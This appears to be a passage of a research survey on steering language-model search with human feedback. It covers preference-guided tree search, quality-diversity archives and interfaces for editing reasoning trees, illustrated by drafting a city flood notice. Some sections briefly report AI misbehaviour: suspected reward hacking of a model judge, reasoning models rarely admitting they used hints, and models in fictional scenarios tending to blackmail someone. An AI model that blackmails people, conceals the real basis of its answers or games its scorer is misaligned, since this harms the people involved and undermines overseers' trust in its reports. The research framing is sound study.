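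Two difficulties remain. First, the person can judge a setting in LILO by its results, but a branch's value depends on drafts that don't exist yet. A utility fitted to its current drafts may therefore underrate a rough but promising start. Second, LILO's acquisition function can propose any combination of settings, but a tree search can only choose among existing nodes. The model still has to write the next draft, so it should receive the official's comment too. Otherwise the search may expand B because the official likes stories, and the model may write another one with a drowned car.

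### LISTEN: leaving the choice to the model

In LILO, the language model plays a supporting role. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) groups LILO with methods whose search policy stays fixed during a run. It proposes an agent that can instead accept, adjust or override the statistical model's recommendations. LISTEN goes further and drops the statistical model. Jovine, Ye and colleagues designed it for choosing one item from a long existing list, as described in *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025). The person describes their priorities once, in writing, and answers no further questions.

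LISTEN has two versions. In LISTEN-U, the language model writes a weight for each numerical attribute, such as price or battery life, and a program uses the weights to score the whole list. The model then reads the full description of the top item, criticises it and revises the weights. In LISTEN-T, the model reads a random batch of items and picks the best one. After several batches, it picks an overall winner from those choices.

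The researchers tested both versions on two sets of flights, a set of headphones and 4,938 possible exam timetables for a university. For each set, one experienced person wrote the description and ranked 11 to 16 of the best items. Both versions tended to beat simple baselines, including a single request to rank the whole list. The results of four other people who worked from the same descriptions varied widely. The best of them did very well, but many of their top choices were missing from the original person's ranking. A written description evidently leaves a lot open to interpretation, even for a human reader.

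LISTEN-U works only if a weighted sum can express the person's preference. To measure this, Jovine and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the top item was one that the person had ranked. The share was 34% for one set of flights but only 0.15% for the timetables. Strict requirements, which are hard to express as a weighted sum, cause much of the problem. When the researchers removed them from the headphone description, the share rose from 5.5% to 24%, and LISTEN-U improved significantly. The flood notice would have the same problem if a program did not already enforce its strict requirements.

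LISTEN-T has no such restriction and was more consistent, but it can only choose from the timetables sampled into its batches. With 24 batches of 32 timetables drawn from 4,938, the best one has about a 14% chance of being shown to the model. A city with 100 finished drafts wouldn't have this problem, and LISTEN-T could produce a shortlist with little computation. But it gives no measure of uncertainty, so it can't be used to decide which drafts the official should compare.

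The most worrying result came when Jovine and colleagues deleted the person's description and left only the model's role and the definitions of the attributes. Llama 3.3 generally did worse without the description. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google, did about as well in most settings, so its choices seem to have reflected its built-in preferences about flights and timetables more than the person's. Newer models may be better at this, but the test is easy to repeat. The city can run its search once with the official's comments and once without them. If the same draft wins both times, the comments probably aren't steering the search.

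## Keeping different kinds of answers in the search

When an official's feedback steers the search, it can also narrow the search too soon. After the two clicks for story draft B, a new draft that closely resembles B starts with a utility of 0.47, while one that resembles A equally closely starts at −0.23. If utility has a weight of 0.2, the draft like A needs a score 0.14 higher from the model to tie with the draft like B.

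The official's next batch will then be mostly stories, so the next comparisons will be between two stories. These comparisons help the search find a better story but provide no evidence about tables or checklists. UCT still occasionally visits A and C, but if the screen lists drafts by score, the official may never see the resulting drafts, and a preference based on one early draft of each kind may go uncorrected.

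*DIVE* (2025) notes that training a model on preferences also often makes its answers less varied, and that the effect grows over repeated rounds.

Language models also narrow a search even when they have no preferences to follow. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models alter short robot-control programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so no score guided the search. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes returned to a program structure already visited in that chain. Random mutation, the older method, did not converge in this way. An official's clicks on stories therefore add to the model's existing tendency to narrow the search.

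### Different wording and different ideas

The programs in that experiment still looked varied because the model kept swapping details such as LEFT and RIGHT inside the same template. Gurkan and colleagues revealed the repetition by replacing every action, direction and condition with a placeholder and counting the distinct templates that remained. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports a similar pattern in long conversations among three models, whose wording kept growing more varied while the range of meanings stayed limited.

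*An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (Ran, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses "principle" to mean the design idea behind a family of candidates. For the notice, "follow one street through the last flood" is a principle. Twenty drafts about twenty streets are different candidates with the same principle, but a program that counts shared words would rate them as varied. Someone could see the repetition by blanking out the street names, times and water depths and comparing the outlines.

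### Branching on choices instead of chance

The usual way to get varied drafts is to raise the model's temperature setting, so that it picks less likely words more often. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a tree search that branches on named choices, called actions. A controller picks several actions from a list, such as a topic and a rhetorical structure. A generator writes one reasoning step for each, and an evaluator decides which steps to keep. To get an argument from example, the program starts the step with "For example", and the model has to continue from there.

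They tested the branching on NoveltyBench, a set of 100 creative-writing prompts, with eight responses to each. The actions combined a personality trait with the age group of the intended audience. Diversity is the number of meaningfully different responses among the eight, according to a trained classifier, and a model scored the quality. These results are for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

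| Method | Diversity at temperature 0.5 | Diversity at temperature 1.0 | Quality at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1.68 | 2.41 | 2.25 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 1.97 | 2.78 | 2.40 |
| Tree of Thoughts, with the actions in the prompt | 2.38 | 3.29 | 2.70 |
| Chain of thought, with the actions in the prompt | 2.98 | 3.76 | 3.23 |
| STATe-of-Thoughts | 4.24 | 4.94 | 3.73 |

Structured choices produced more variety at the lowest temperature than any other method did at the highest. Human writers still scored higher, at 5.58 for diversity and 4.37 for quality. The trees in this test were only one level deep, so the result shows how varied new branches are but not how much of that variety would remain after several rounds of selection.

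The method also requires setting the opening words of the model's reply, which the main commercial models do not allow. A city using one of those models could only list the actions in the prompt, which would bring a smaller gain.

Because the actions behind every branch are recorded, researchers can also look for combinations that nobody has tried. Bamberger and colleagues generated 5,000 arguments on each topic and fitted a statistical model to predict quality from the actions and their order. They then wrote new arguments from untried sequences with high predicted quality. A model judge preferred these to arguments from the original top 5% in 68% of comparisons between texts of similar length. In a separate check with 288 people, the judge agreed with the majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time.

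### An archive with a place for each kind

Generating varied branches helps only if the search keeps more than one kind. A search that keeps only the three highest-scoring drafts may keep three stories, even if the model wrote many kinds of draft. Quality-diversity search looks for the best candidate of each kind and keeps them in an archive. Its best-known form is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015.

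The builder first chooses the dimensions on which candidates should differ and divides them into cells. For the flood notice, these might be tone and amount of detail, measured in words. The scores follow the city's criteria:

| | Under 100 words | 100 to 200 words | Over 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | empty | empty | C, questions and answers: 0.65 |
| Matter-of-fact | D, checklist: 0.50 | empty | A, figures first: 0.70 |
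| Urgent | empty | B, story of one street: 0.75 | empty |

The search then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a draft from the archive at random.
2. The model rewrites that draft.
3. An evaluator scores the new draft and determines which cell it belongs to.
4. If the cell is empty, the draft goes in. If the cell is occupied, the draft with the higher score stays.

Suppose the search picks A, and the model cuts it to 150 words in the same tone. The new draft scores only 0.50, but it fills the empty middle cell and can become a parent. The search would discard an urgent draft of the same length and score, because B already holds its cell with a score of 0.75. Researchers usually report coverage (the share of cells filled) and the QD score (the sum of the best scores in all the cells). The shortened draft raises coverage from four cells to five and the QD score from 2.60 to 3.10.

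An archive preserves only the differences that its dimensions describe, so all nine cells could fill with notices that tell people to drive to higher ground. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) shows this problem in stories about a spy and a politician. When the archive sorted stories by which character was the hero, many of them neglected how the two dealt with each other. At least one dimension should therefore describe an idea, such as whether the notice is organised by street, time or type of household.

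Some systems keep several separate populations instead of a grid. This works only if the populations rarely exchange candidates. In a circle-packing experiment, *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) found that frequent exchange merged two populations into one.

### Learning from people which differences matter

The official may not be able to name the dimensions in advance. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn them from judgements of similarity:

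1. A person sees three items and says whether the second or the third is more like the first.
2. A program turns each item into a list of features and reduces that list to a few numbers, written z. The experiments used two.
3. Training adjusts this reduction so that items people consider similar end up close together.
4. The two numbers become the dimensions of a MAP-Elites archive.
5. As the search finds better items, the person judges some of those too. The program updates the dimensions and files the archive's contents again.

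If the person says that the second item is more like the first, the loss for that judgement is

L = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

D is the distance between two items, and m is a margin the builder sets. Suppose m is 0.5, and the official says a story about Mill Lane is more like a story about the school than like a table of water depths. If the Mill Lane story is 0.8 from the school story and 0.6 from the table, the loss is 0.7. Once training has changed these distances to 0.4 and 1.0, the loss is zero and this judgement has no further effect.

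Ding and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, a robotic arm had to reach as many positions as possible with evenly bent joints, and the method received 1,000 judgements. In the second, the method used 200 judgements to find controllers that took a robot to different parts of a maze. For both, a program simulated the judgements from the true positions. The method used a quarter of the judgements at the start and another quarter at each of 10%, 25% and 50% of the run.

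The table gives QD scores. AURORA learns dimensions from the data without any feedback, and its scores are for the best of its four versions.

| Task | AURORA | All judgements at the start | Judgements spread over the run | True positions as dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, everything found during the run | 53.0 | 54.5 | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| Arm, final archive | 18.3 | 31.8 | 56.4 | 74.8 |
| Maze, everything found during the run | 40.0 | 35.6 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
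| Maze, final archive | 22.9 | 23.7 | 22.5 | 42.7 |

When judgements were spread over the run, the search found nearly as much as it did with the true dimensions. Asking for them all at the start worked less well, probably because the first random items differ in ways that matter little later. The final archive was a weaker result. In the maze, it kept only about half of what the true dimensions would have kept and did no better than the alternatives. With learned dimensions, it therefore makes sense to save every candidate, including those the archive drops.

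The third task was to produce varied images from one prompt with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. DreamSim, a model trained on people's answers about 20,000 image triplets, predicted all 10,000 judgements used in this run. In a blind study with 100 prompts and 50 ratings for each, raters preferred the set from the new method in 58.4% of answers and the highest-scoring images from ordinary sampling in 31.9%. They judged the new set more diverse in 66.7% of answers and the ordinary set more diverse in 24.8%.

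The method tolerated some error. In the arm task, reversing 5% of the judgements made no significant difference. With 20% reversed, it still did better than the version that received perfect judgements at the start.

Despite the method's name, no person answered similarity questions during any of the runs. If an official needs a minute to judge each set of three short notices, 200 judgements would take over three hours and 1,000 would take about 17. Ding and colleagues found that in the arm task, the QD score rose with the share of held-back judgements that the learned dimensions predicted correctly. The city could therefore set 20 answers aside and stop asking once the share predicted correctly levels off.

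### What quality-diversity search has shown on text

The text experiments below used dimensions that people wrote down or a model's opinion of what was new. None learned dimensions from people's similarity judgements, so it is still unclear how well Ding and colleagues' method would work on notices or lines of reasoning.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* used language models to write, score and sort text. Its poetry test used a grid of five genres and five tones, and GPT-4 rewrote poems for 200 rounds. The archive reached a QD score of 130, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance. But asking GPT-4 directly for a poem in a randomly chosen genre and tone did about as well as the best version of the search. When the dimensions are known, a city might get most of the search's benefit by requesting one draft for each cell.

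Human ratings showed a much smaller advantage. Co-authors and colleagues rated opinion pieces and stories without knowing which method had produced them. Their ratings gave the archive a QD score of 0.772, against 0.767 for repeated use of one fixed prompt, and the fixed prompt's texts had higher average quality. The authors also suspect reward hacking, because the model's scores matched human opinion less well at the very top of the scale.

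*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) does not use a grid. Its system recommends items, such as companies to buy, and writes a reason for each. A model compares each recommendation with its three nearest neighbours in the archive. If the model classifies the recommendation as new, the system adds it to the archive. Otherwise, the recommendation must beat its nearest neighbour in a blind comparison. A selection rule favours items that look promising or are far from everything in the archive.

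For an imagined acquisition by Disney, the full system collected 214 recommendations with an average score of 2.91 out of 10. A simpler version that chose companies at random and worked without earlier examples collected 85, with an average of 2.40. Both versions used the same archive rules, so comparing them doesn't show how much the archive helped. When real readers' star ratings of children's books replaced the model's scores, the full system had no clear advantage in quality. Those ratings were for the books, so they don't measure the quality of the written reasons.

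*EliteReplay* (2026) uses an archive closer to language model reasoning, in which each cell holds one approach to solving a question. The search first targets approaches that have no solution, starting with those it has attempted least often. It files each solution under the approach the model used, which may differ from the one requested. The city should also file answers by the approach used, since a model asked for a checklist may return the story of Mill Lane formatted as bullet points.

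### Letting a choice move the search

An archive can hold a much wider range of answers than an official cares about. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2023) lets the user's choices determine which region the search develops. The paper applies this to apartment design, using an archive of 64 × 64 cells that sorts layouts by how compact the rooms are and how close the walls are to right angles.

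The system shows four layouts from a window of 9 × 9 cells, and the user picks one. The window then centres on the chosen layout. The search picks parents 10,000 times from inside the window, but their offspring can land anywhere in the archive. The system then shows four new layouts.

Sfikas and colleagues tested this with 12 artificial users, each following a formula. When the system drew its options from the corners of the window, the layouts in the archive after ten choices matched the user's taste better on average than those from ordinary MAP-Elites in all 12 cases. Ordinary MAP-Elites had better coverage in all 12. Options from the corners differed most from one another, while options from the middle of clusters tended to have higher quality.

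Some simulated users changed their taste after five choices. When one user's taste reversed completely, the window had to move back across the archive. The system needed about five more choices to come close to matching ordinary MAP-Elites, and overtook it only later. A person who is still working out what they want may reverse their taste more than once, so the city should start with a wide window and draw one of the four options from outside it.

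The test was also favourable because every artificial user's taste depended on the archive's two dimensions. If the official cares about something else, such as whether the notice sounds like the city, moving a window over tone and length won't help much.

In *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* (2025), the user instead marks a region of interest and can change it at any time. The search then looks for as much variety as possible inside that region. This would suit an official who knows the notice must fit on a postcard but is open to any version that fits.

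### A bank of ideas from experts

Different kinds of answers can also come from earlier human work. In *Idea Search*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) added a bank of ideas to a tree search over programs. The task was to combine single-cell gene measurements from different experiments without letting technical differences hide the biology.

A model split summaries of existing expert methods into a bank of 30 short ideas, such as "merge per-batch nearest-neighbor sets". At each step, the search picks a program and an idea, and the model rewrites the program to use the idea. The system then tests the new program and adds any new ideas in the program to the bank. An idea's score is the average score of the programs that use it.

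The search picks ideas either at random or by the highest value of

1/r + (α/N)·√(ln(1 + T) / (1 + t))

Here r is the idea's rank, t is the number of times the search has used it, T is the total uses across all ideas, N is the number of ideas in the bank, and α sets the weight on exploration. The first term is 1 for the top-ranked idea and 0.1 for the tenth. With 30 ideas, 300 uses and α = 1, an idea tried once gets a bonus of only 0.06, so after one poor attempt the search may not try it again for a long time.

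The ordinary tree search stopped improving after about 300 programs, with a mean score of 0.678 over five runs. With the bank, the mean rose to 0.697 under either rule. The best program in any setting scored 0.728, compared with 0.694 for the best program found without ideas. Wang and colleagues note that the gain in the mean was about as large as the variation between runs. They tested one task and one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

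More breadth did not reliably help. Adding 49 ideas proposed by a model raised the mean from 0.692 to 0.703 when the search used the formula, but lowered it from 0.712 to 0.698 when the search picked at random. Raising α to 4 lowered the mean from 0.712 to 0.703. These differences are also small, but they give no reason to add every idea a model can suggest to a bank.

The city could build its bank from notices that other towns have used. One might name the nearest shelter and another the person to phone for a lift. Officials can read a list like this in a few minutes and add what they know, which is easier than reading dozens of drafts.

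### What breadth costs

Dividing drafts among cells leaves fewer in each, so the best draft in a cell tends to be worse than the best overall. In the earlier example with a bell curve, a perfect judge choosing from 100 drafts found one worth 2.5 on average. If the same drafts fall evenly into nine cells, the best in each is worth about 1.6 on average. This doesn't matter if the official would accept the best draft of any kind, but someone who wanted an urgent, medium-length notice all along gets a draft worth about 0.9 less. Small runs make the problem worse. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), 30 candidates typically filled 15 to 20 cells, so there was little competition within each cell.

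Computing costs are moderate by comparison. A run of 1,000 evaluations in *QD-Rec* cost between $13 and $62. At those prices, running 10,000 evaluations between clicks, as in the apartment experiment, would cost $130 to $620 each time. An interactive search over text therefore needs far fewer evaluations between clicks.

Readers' attention runs out sooner. Nobody at the city will read 214 recommendations, and even nine full notices take at least nine minutes to read. Poor drafts also make variety harder to notice. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests that people may rate a set of stories low on diversity because the stories are bad, even when they differ. It makes sense to keep the whole archive but show only about four drafts at a time, each from a different cell and above a minimum score.

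Variety is most useful at the start. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), one model wrote practice questions for another over repeated rounds of training. Nearly all the loss of variety came between the first and second rounds, while measures of wording stayed flat. The city should therefore fill its archive before the official makes the first comparison, because there may be little variety left to preserve later.

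### Signs that a search has narrowed too soon

A search that has found the best approach also stops changing, so repetition alone proves little. Ran and colleagues look for three signs together: the drafts share very few principles, the best score has stopped improving with at least 30% of the budget left, and a clearly better solution is known to exist. They measure the first with an effective count,

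N = e^(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of the kept candidates that follow each principle. If eight of the ten best notices are stories, one puts figures first and one is a checklist, the effective count is 1.9, although the list contains three kinds. For programs that run on graphics chips, Ran and colleagues treated a count of 2 or less among the ten fastest as narrow.

They applied the test to 161 runs on molecules, networks and graphics-chip programs. They found all three signs in 55.3% of the runs and weaker evidence of narrowing in another 23%. These shares depend on the thresholds they chose, but the problem is clearly common.

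The usual remedies did little. Of 65 molecule runs that used a higher temperature, several models or web search, 53.8% still had all three signs. Telling the model the principle behind a better solution helped in some runs but not others. In the graphics-chip task, approaches whose first attempt was weak tended to get less work afterwards, so a new principle may need several attempts before its score is informative.

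The city can check for the three signs in a few minutes. Someone labels the ten best drafts by organising idea, checks when the best score last rose, and asks the official whether another town's notice is still better than all ten. If the signs suggest the search has narrowed, it should write five or six drafts of a neglected kind, each improving on the last. The official then compares the best one with the leading story, without seeing the scores. If the story wins, the official probably does prefer stories. If the checklist wins, the early clicks had too much influence, and the city should lower their weight before continuing.

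## Letting people read and edit a tree of reasoning

So far the official has judged finished drafts, but a draft's fault may come from an earlier step in the reasoning. For example, the model might assume that every household has a car, then write a story and a checklist that both tell residents to drive to higher ground. Correcting the two drafts leaves that assumption in place for the next one. If the official can see the reasoning as a tree and edit the node that contains the assumption, one change may correct every draft below it.

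Three research systems let people read and edit a tree of reasoning. *iToT* (Boyle, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) adds a web page to Tree of Thoughts where the user decides what to expand. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, which uses GPT-4o to split DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning into a tree of topics. *VIDEE* (Lee, Ji and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner for analysing large collections of text. Its Monte Carlo tree search can pause after every iteration so that a person can change the tree.

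| | iToT | Hippo | VIDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A node holds | One reasoning step and its rank | One topic from the model's reasoning | One step of a plan, the reason for it and three scores |
| Nodes on screen | Two to five new ones per expansion | The whole chain, one node after another | Two new ones per expansion, about 80 in a complete tree |
| The person can | Choose what to expand, add a step | Add, edit, delete or regenerate a node, answer a question | Add, delete or regenerate nodes, choose what to expand, change a score or a criterion |
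| After a change | The model continues from the added step | The model writes a new answer from the edited reasoning | The search resumes from the changed tree |

### What a node shows and how many appear

The official can correct a node labelled "every household can leave by car" at a glance, but would have to open one labelled "evacuation advice" to find anything wrong with it. VIDEE gives each node a label, a description and a coloured bar for its combined score, and shows the explanation of each score only when the user points at it.

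The number of nodes grows quickly. Five options at each of three levels make 155 nodes if the system expands everything, but only 15 if it expands just the node the user picks. Hippo shows the whole chain in the order the model wrote it, finishing one topic before starting the next. Many of its users wanted to see the main topics first and open the ones that interested them. They could collapse parts of the tree, but nobody did so while it was growing, and only three did so afterwards. A tree for the flood notice should probably start collapsed. (A population of programs has no single tree and needs a different display.)

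Models also generate the same step in different words. iToT groups these steps into a stack that the user can open. It finds them either by comparing numerical representations of the sentences or by checking whether each sentence implies the other. The second method looks safer for the notice because it would separate "leave by car tonight" from "do not leave by car tonight".

*Narrative Studio* (Ghaffari and Hokamp, 2025) prevents repeats in branching stories by showing the model its earlier suggestions and asking for something else. This saves space but hides how often the model would repeat a step. If four of five attempts give the same step, grouping them in a stack shows how likely the model is to produce it. Boyle and colleagues suggest that when no answers to a factual question group together, the model is probably unsure.

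### Whether the layout helps people find mistakes

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates ten solutions each to school mathematics problems. Nine of the ten contained an error. The students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Each student saw all ten solutions in the same format.

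| Format | Correct verdict | Wrong step found | Mean time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Lines of pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram of linked nodes | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. Verdicts did not differ significantly among the three, and no two formats differed significantly in time.

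A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% on verdicts, more than any of the groups. Finding the wrong step is a better test, and on it the diagram group scored 19 percentage points higher than the plain-text group. But the interactive formats also put the problem beside the solution, summarised its quantities and gave each variable a colour, so the diagram may explain only part of that difference. The city could copy those features without drawing a tree, for instance by keeping its flood map and list of facts next to the reasoning.

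The solutions had four to seven steps, and a careful reader could check each error. An assumption about cars is harder to catch, because the rest of the page may not contradict it.

### Choosing and adding steps

A user can correct a search with knowledge from an earlier attempt, as in one of Boyle and colleagues' cases. A student wanted to prove that if a graph (a set of points, some joined by lines) is not connected, its complement is connected. The complement joins exactly the pairs of points that the graph leaves unjoined. The model's top-ranked step was to take two points with no path between them in the graph and show that the complement connects them. The student had already tried this and knew that it ignores pairs that do have a path in the graph, so the student picked the lower-ranked step, which was correct.

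Even on the better branch, the model's proof did not make clear what happens to two points that were connected in the original graph. The student added a node saying that this remained to be shown, and the model supplied the argument that any point in a separate piece of the graph is joined to both points in the complement. Adding the missing step required only careful reading, whereas the student had needed experience of a failed attempt to pick the right branch.

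The paper then tries to fix the ranking itself. Telling the evaluator to value steps that "use more of the graph" did not help, but telling it to prefer a global approach to a local one put the correct step first. These are demonstrations without a user study, so they don't show how often users help or harm a search.

### Asking for clarification where it is needed

An early version of Hippo stopped at every node for the user to confirm it, which took too much of the user's attention. The later version stops only where GPT-4o flags a passage that depends on something the user knows or prefers, such as a travel budget. It also skips questions that closely resemble earlier ones. GPT-4o sometimes flags the wrong passages. When a neuroscientist asked about memory, Hippo stopped at the model's remark that it was "a bit fuzzy" on one mechanism, although the neuroscientist had nothing to add.

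Pang and colleagues had 16 people use both Hippo and an editable plain-text display of R1's reasoning to work through personal dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents who resist help. Participants rated both systems from 1 to 7. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the systems were really equal.

| Rating | Editable text | Hippo | p-value |
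|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Helpful layout | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in the decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution in reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |
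| Would use it in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |

The first five differences are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. With nine comparisons, a strict correction lowers the threshold to about 0.0056, and only the first two differences meet it. All nine measures are opinions, and nobody checked whether the answers or decisions were better. Pang and colleagues do not claim that the feedback made the answers more accurate.

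Everyone gave feedback at Hippo's nodes, but they rarely changed anything unless Hippo prompted them. With plain text, only four people typed in their own experiences or opinions. One said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." An edit button alone will therefore get little use, and the official may need a specific question, such as "Can every household leave by car?"

The model can also ask too many questions. One participant began to doubt it because it asked for confirmation so often. Ratings for caution were split, with seven people becoming more cautious with Hippo and seven less cautious, including one who trusted the answer to follow the feedback already given.

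### Pausing the search to change its scores

VIDEE's user starts with a goal, such as finding the themes in customer comments. At each iteration, the search adds two possible next steps to the plan, and three models rate each step from 1 to 5 on three criteria:

- **Complexity**: the step is simple enough to run as a single operation.
- **Coherence**: it follows logically from the step before.
- **Importance**: the goal requires it.

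The system averages the three models' ratings and combines the criteria into one reward per step. The reward for a whole path is the geometric mean of its steps' rewards, which penalises paths with a weak step. Three steps with rewards of 0.7 each give a path reward of 0.70, while steps with rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give only 0.62, even though their ordinary average is the same. The search then passes the rewards up the tree, as Monte Carlo tree search normally does.

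An expansion takes about five seconds and costs half a US cent, so a person can inspect each result. During a pause, the user can delete a branch, add a step, pick the next node or correct a score. If the user explains the correction, the system shows the explanation to the judges as an example when they score later nodes. For example, an official who explains why a step about flooded cars scored too high may not have to repeat the explanation.

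Lee and colleagues tested VIDEE with six graduate students, two of whom were experts in analysing text. All six completed the task of finding the main concepts in 100 research abstracts. Most preferred to finish one promising plan before looking at alternatives, because a search that kept switching between branches gave them too many options. This is a reasonable way to read a tree if the system keeps the other branches and the person goes back to them.

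The students saw little need to correct the scores. The criteria were explicit and the judges seemed consistent, so the students treated the scores as advice. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they had not rigorously compared these judges with people.

There is also no evidence yet that steering improved the plans. The study with students had no group that worked without steering. In a separate test, a reasoning model preferred VIDEE's plans to experts' plans in 6 of 10 comparisons, but VIDEE made those plans without any human input. Both experts wanted to compare plans by the results they produced, which the interface did not allow. For the notice, that would mean showing a short draft from each branch beside its reasoning.

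### What to recompute after an edit

Suppose the official changes "every household can leave by car" to "some households have no car". Everything the model wrote below that node depends on the old version. A prototype in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) puts the edit on a new branch and keeps the original. It records who made the change, which words it affected and what text the model received afterwards. Selecting a passage to inspect it doesn't change what the model will read, so a user can explore the tree without steering the model by accident.

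Designers must next decide how much of the old reasoning to send back to the model. People usually correct the faulty middle of a chain and may leave later steps that still contain the error. The system in *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the text before the edit, puts the edit in bold and removes everything after it except any section headings. It also hides numbers outside the edit, because familiar numbers can lead a model back to a memorised answer.

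Even then, the model may repeat its mistake if the edited text is too close to the original, so another model can rewrite the text first. On science and mathematics questions, the method corrected errors over 25% more successfully than pointing them out in chat, and used about 40% less text. These results are for the whole procedure, so the edit itself may account for only part of the gain. Hiding numbers would also be a bad idea for a flood notice, which depends on times and water depths.

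The system also needs to update the scores. In the original position, branch C has five drafts with an average score of 0.60. Suppose three of them depend on the assumption about cars and average 0.50, while the other two average 0.75. If the official replaces the assumption but the system keeps all five scores, UCT expands C once, then returns to A if the new draft scores 0.60.

If the system removes the three outdated drafts from the averages and visit counts, C's total rises from 0.987 to 1.345. The search then writes five new drafts in C, again worth 0.60 each, before it returns to A. The second method tests the correction more fairly, because drafts based on the old assumption no longer count against it. The old drafts can stay on the original branch for comparison.

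### Whether the displayed reasoning affects the answer

An edit is useful only if it changes what the model writes next, and the reasoning on screen may not be what produced the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models acknowledged using a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases, and a comparison of 12 open-weight models whose measured faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. For example, the model may write in a node that a checklist suits older readers but have chosen the checklist for another reason.

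Hippo highlights the nodes that match each sentence of the answer. GPT-4o finds these matches by comparing meanings, so, as Pang and colleagues note, a match does not show that the node caused the sentence.

An edit can work even if the original reasoning was a poor explanation of the model's answer. When the system regenerates from the edited node, the new text becomes part of the model's input, like the prompt. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took reasoning that a hint had influenced but that never mentioned the hint, and gave parts of it to the same model without the hint. Across 40 questions, the model became more likely to choose the hinted answer as it received more of that reasoning, so the text affected the answer even though it left out the real reason for it.

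But a model may give an edited input little weight. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to fill in a structure and then give the result it implies. In one task, a model marked each item of a chemistry rubric true or false and then gave the total score. The researchers then changed the structure and asked for the result again, with the original task still visible to the model. Each edited structure implied exactly one result, so they could tell whether the model had followed the edit.

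On three of the four tasks, the share of results that matched the structure fell by an average of 18 to 23 percentage points when they had to match after the edit as well as before. The largest model's results matched its own record of a program's steps 74% of the time before the edit, but only 16% of the time both before and after. The model could apparently work out the answer from the program and ignore the edited record. Models also tended to follow edits that introduced an error more reliably than edits that corrected one, which is discouraging for anyone who edits to fix mistakes.

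Stronger instructions to follow the edited structure helped only a little, and inconsistently. Having a tool calculate the result from the structure nearly closed the gap in most cases. The models were open-weight, and the researchers turned off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode, so current reasoning models may behave differently. The flood notice could still have this problem. If the official changes the deadline in a node from 9 p.m. to 7 p.m. but the fact sheet in the prompt still lists 9 p.m., the model may use the old time. The official should correct both, and a program should insert the deadline into the finished notice.

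### Making an edit more likely to work

Macar and colleagues found that the effect of inserting a sentence into a model's reasoning depends on the sentence's source as well as its meaning. They tested sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns in fictional scenarios where models tended to blackmail someone. Sentences that were handwritten or copied from other reasoning usually had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with the same meaning had larger effects when the model itself had generated them at that point, and some kinds stopped the blackmail entirely.

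An interface can use this result. When the official types "some households have no car", the system could generate 20 continuations from that point, find those that express the same idea and let the official choose one. This takes more computation than inserting the typed sentence, and a result from blackmail scenarios may not hold for public notices. It is therefore worth trying mainly when a typed edit fails.

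Macar and colleagues found that models often restated a deleted idea later, especially if it was part of a plan. An official who deletes the drowned car from one node should therefore also tell the model to leave it out, and a program should search later drafts for it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a finding that steps lose their influence on the answer about 70% to 85% of the way through a chain, so corrections probably work better in early nodes than in late ones.

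The choice of model limits what the official can edit. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, note that developers cannot insert text into the reasoning of proprietary frontier models through their programming interfaces. Hippo used DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public. With a proprietary model, the city would need a tree like those of iToT and VIDEE, whose nodes are ordinary replies that go into the next prompt. The official could edit those replies, but not any hidden reasoning behind them.

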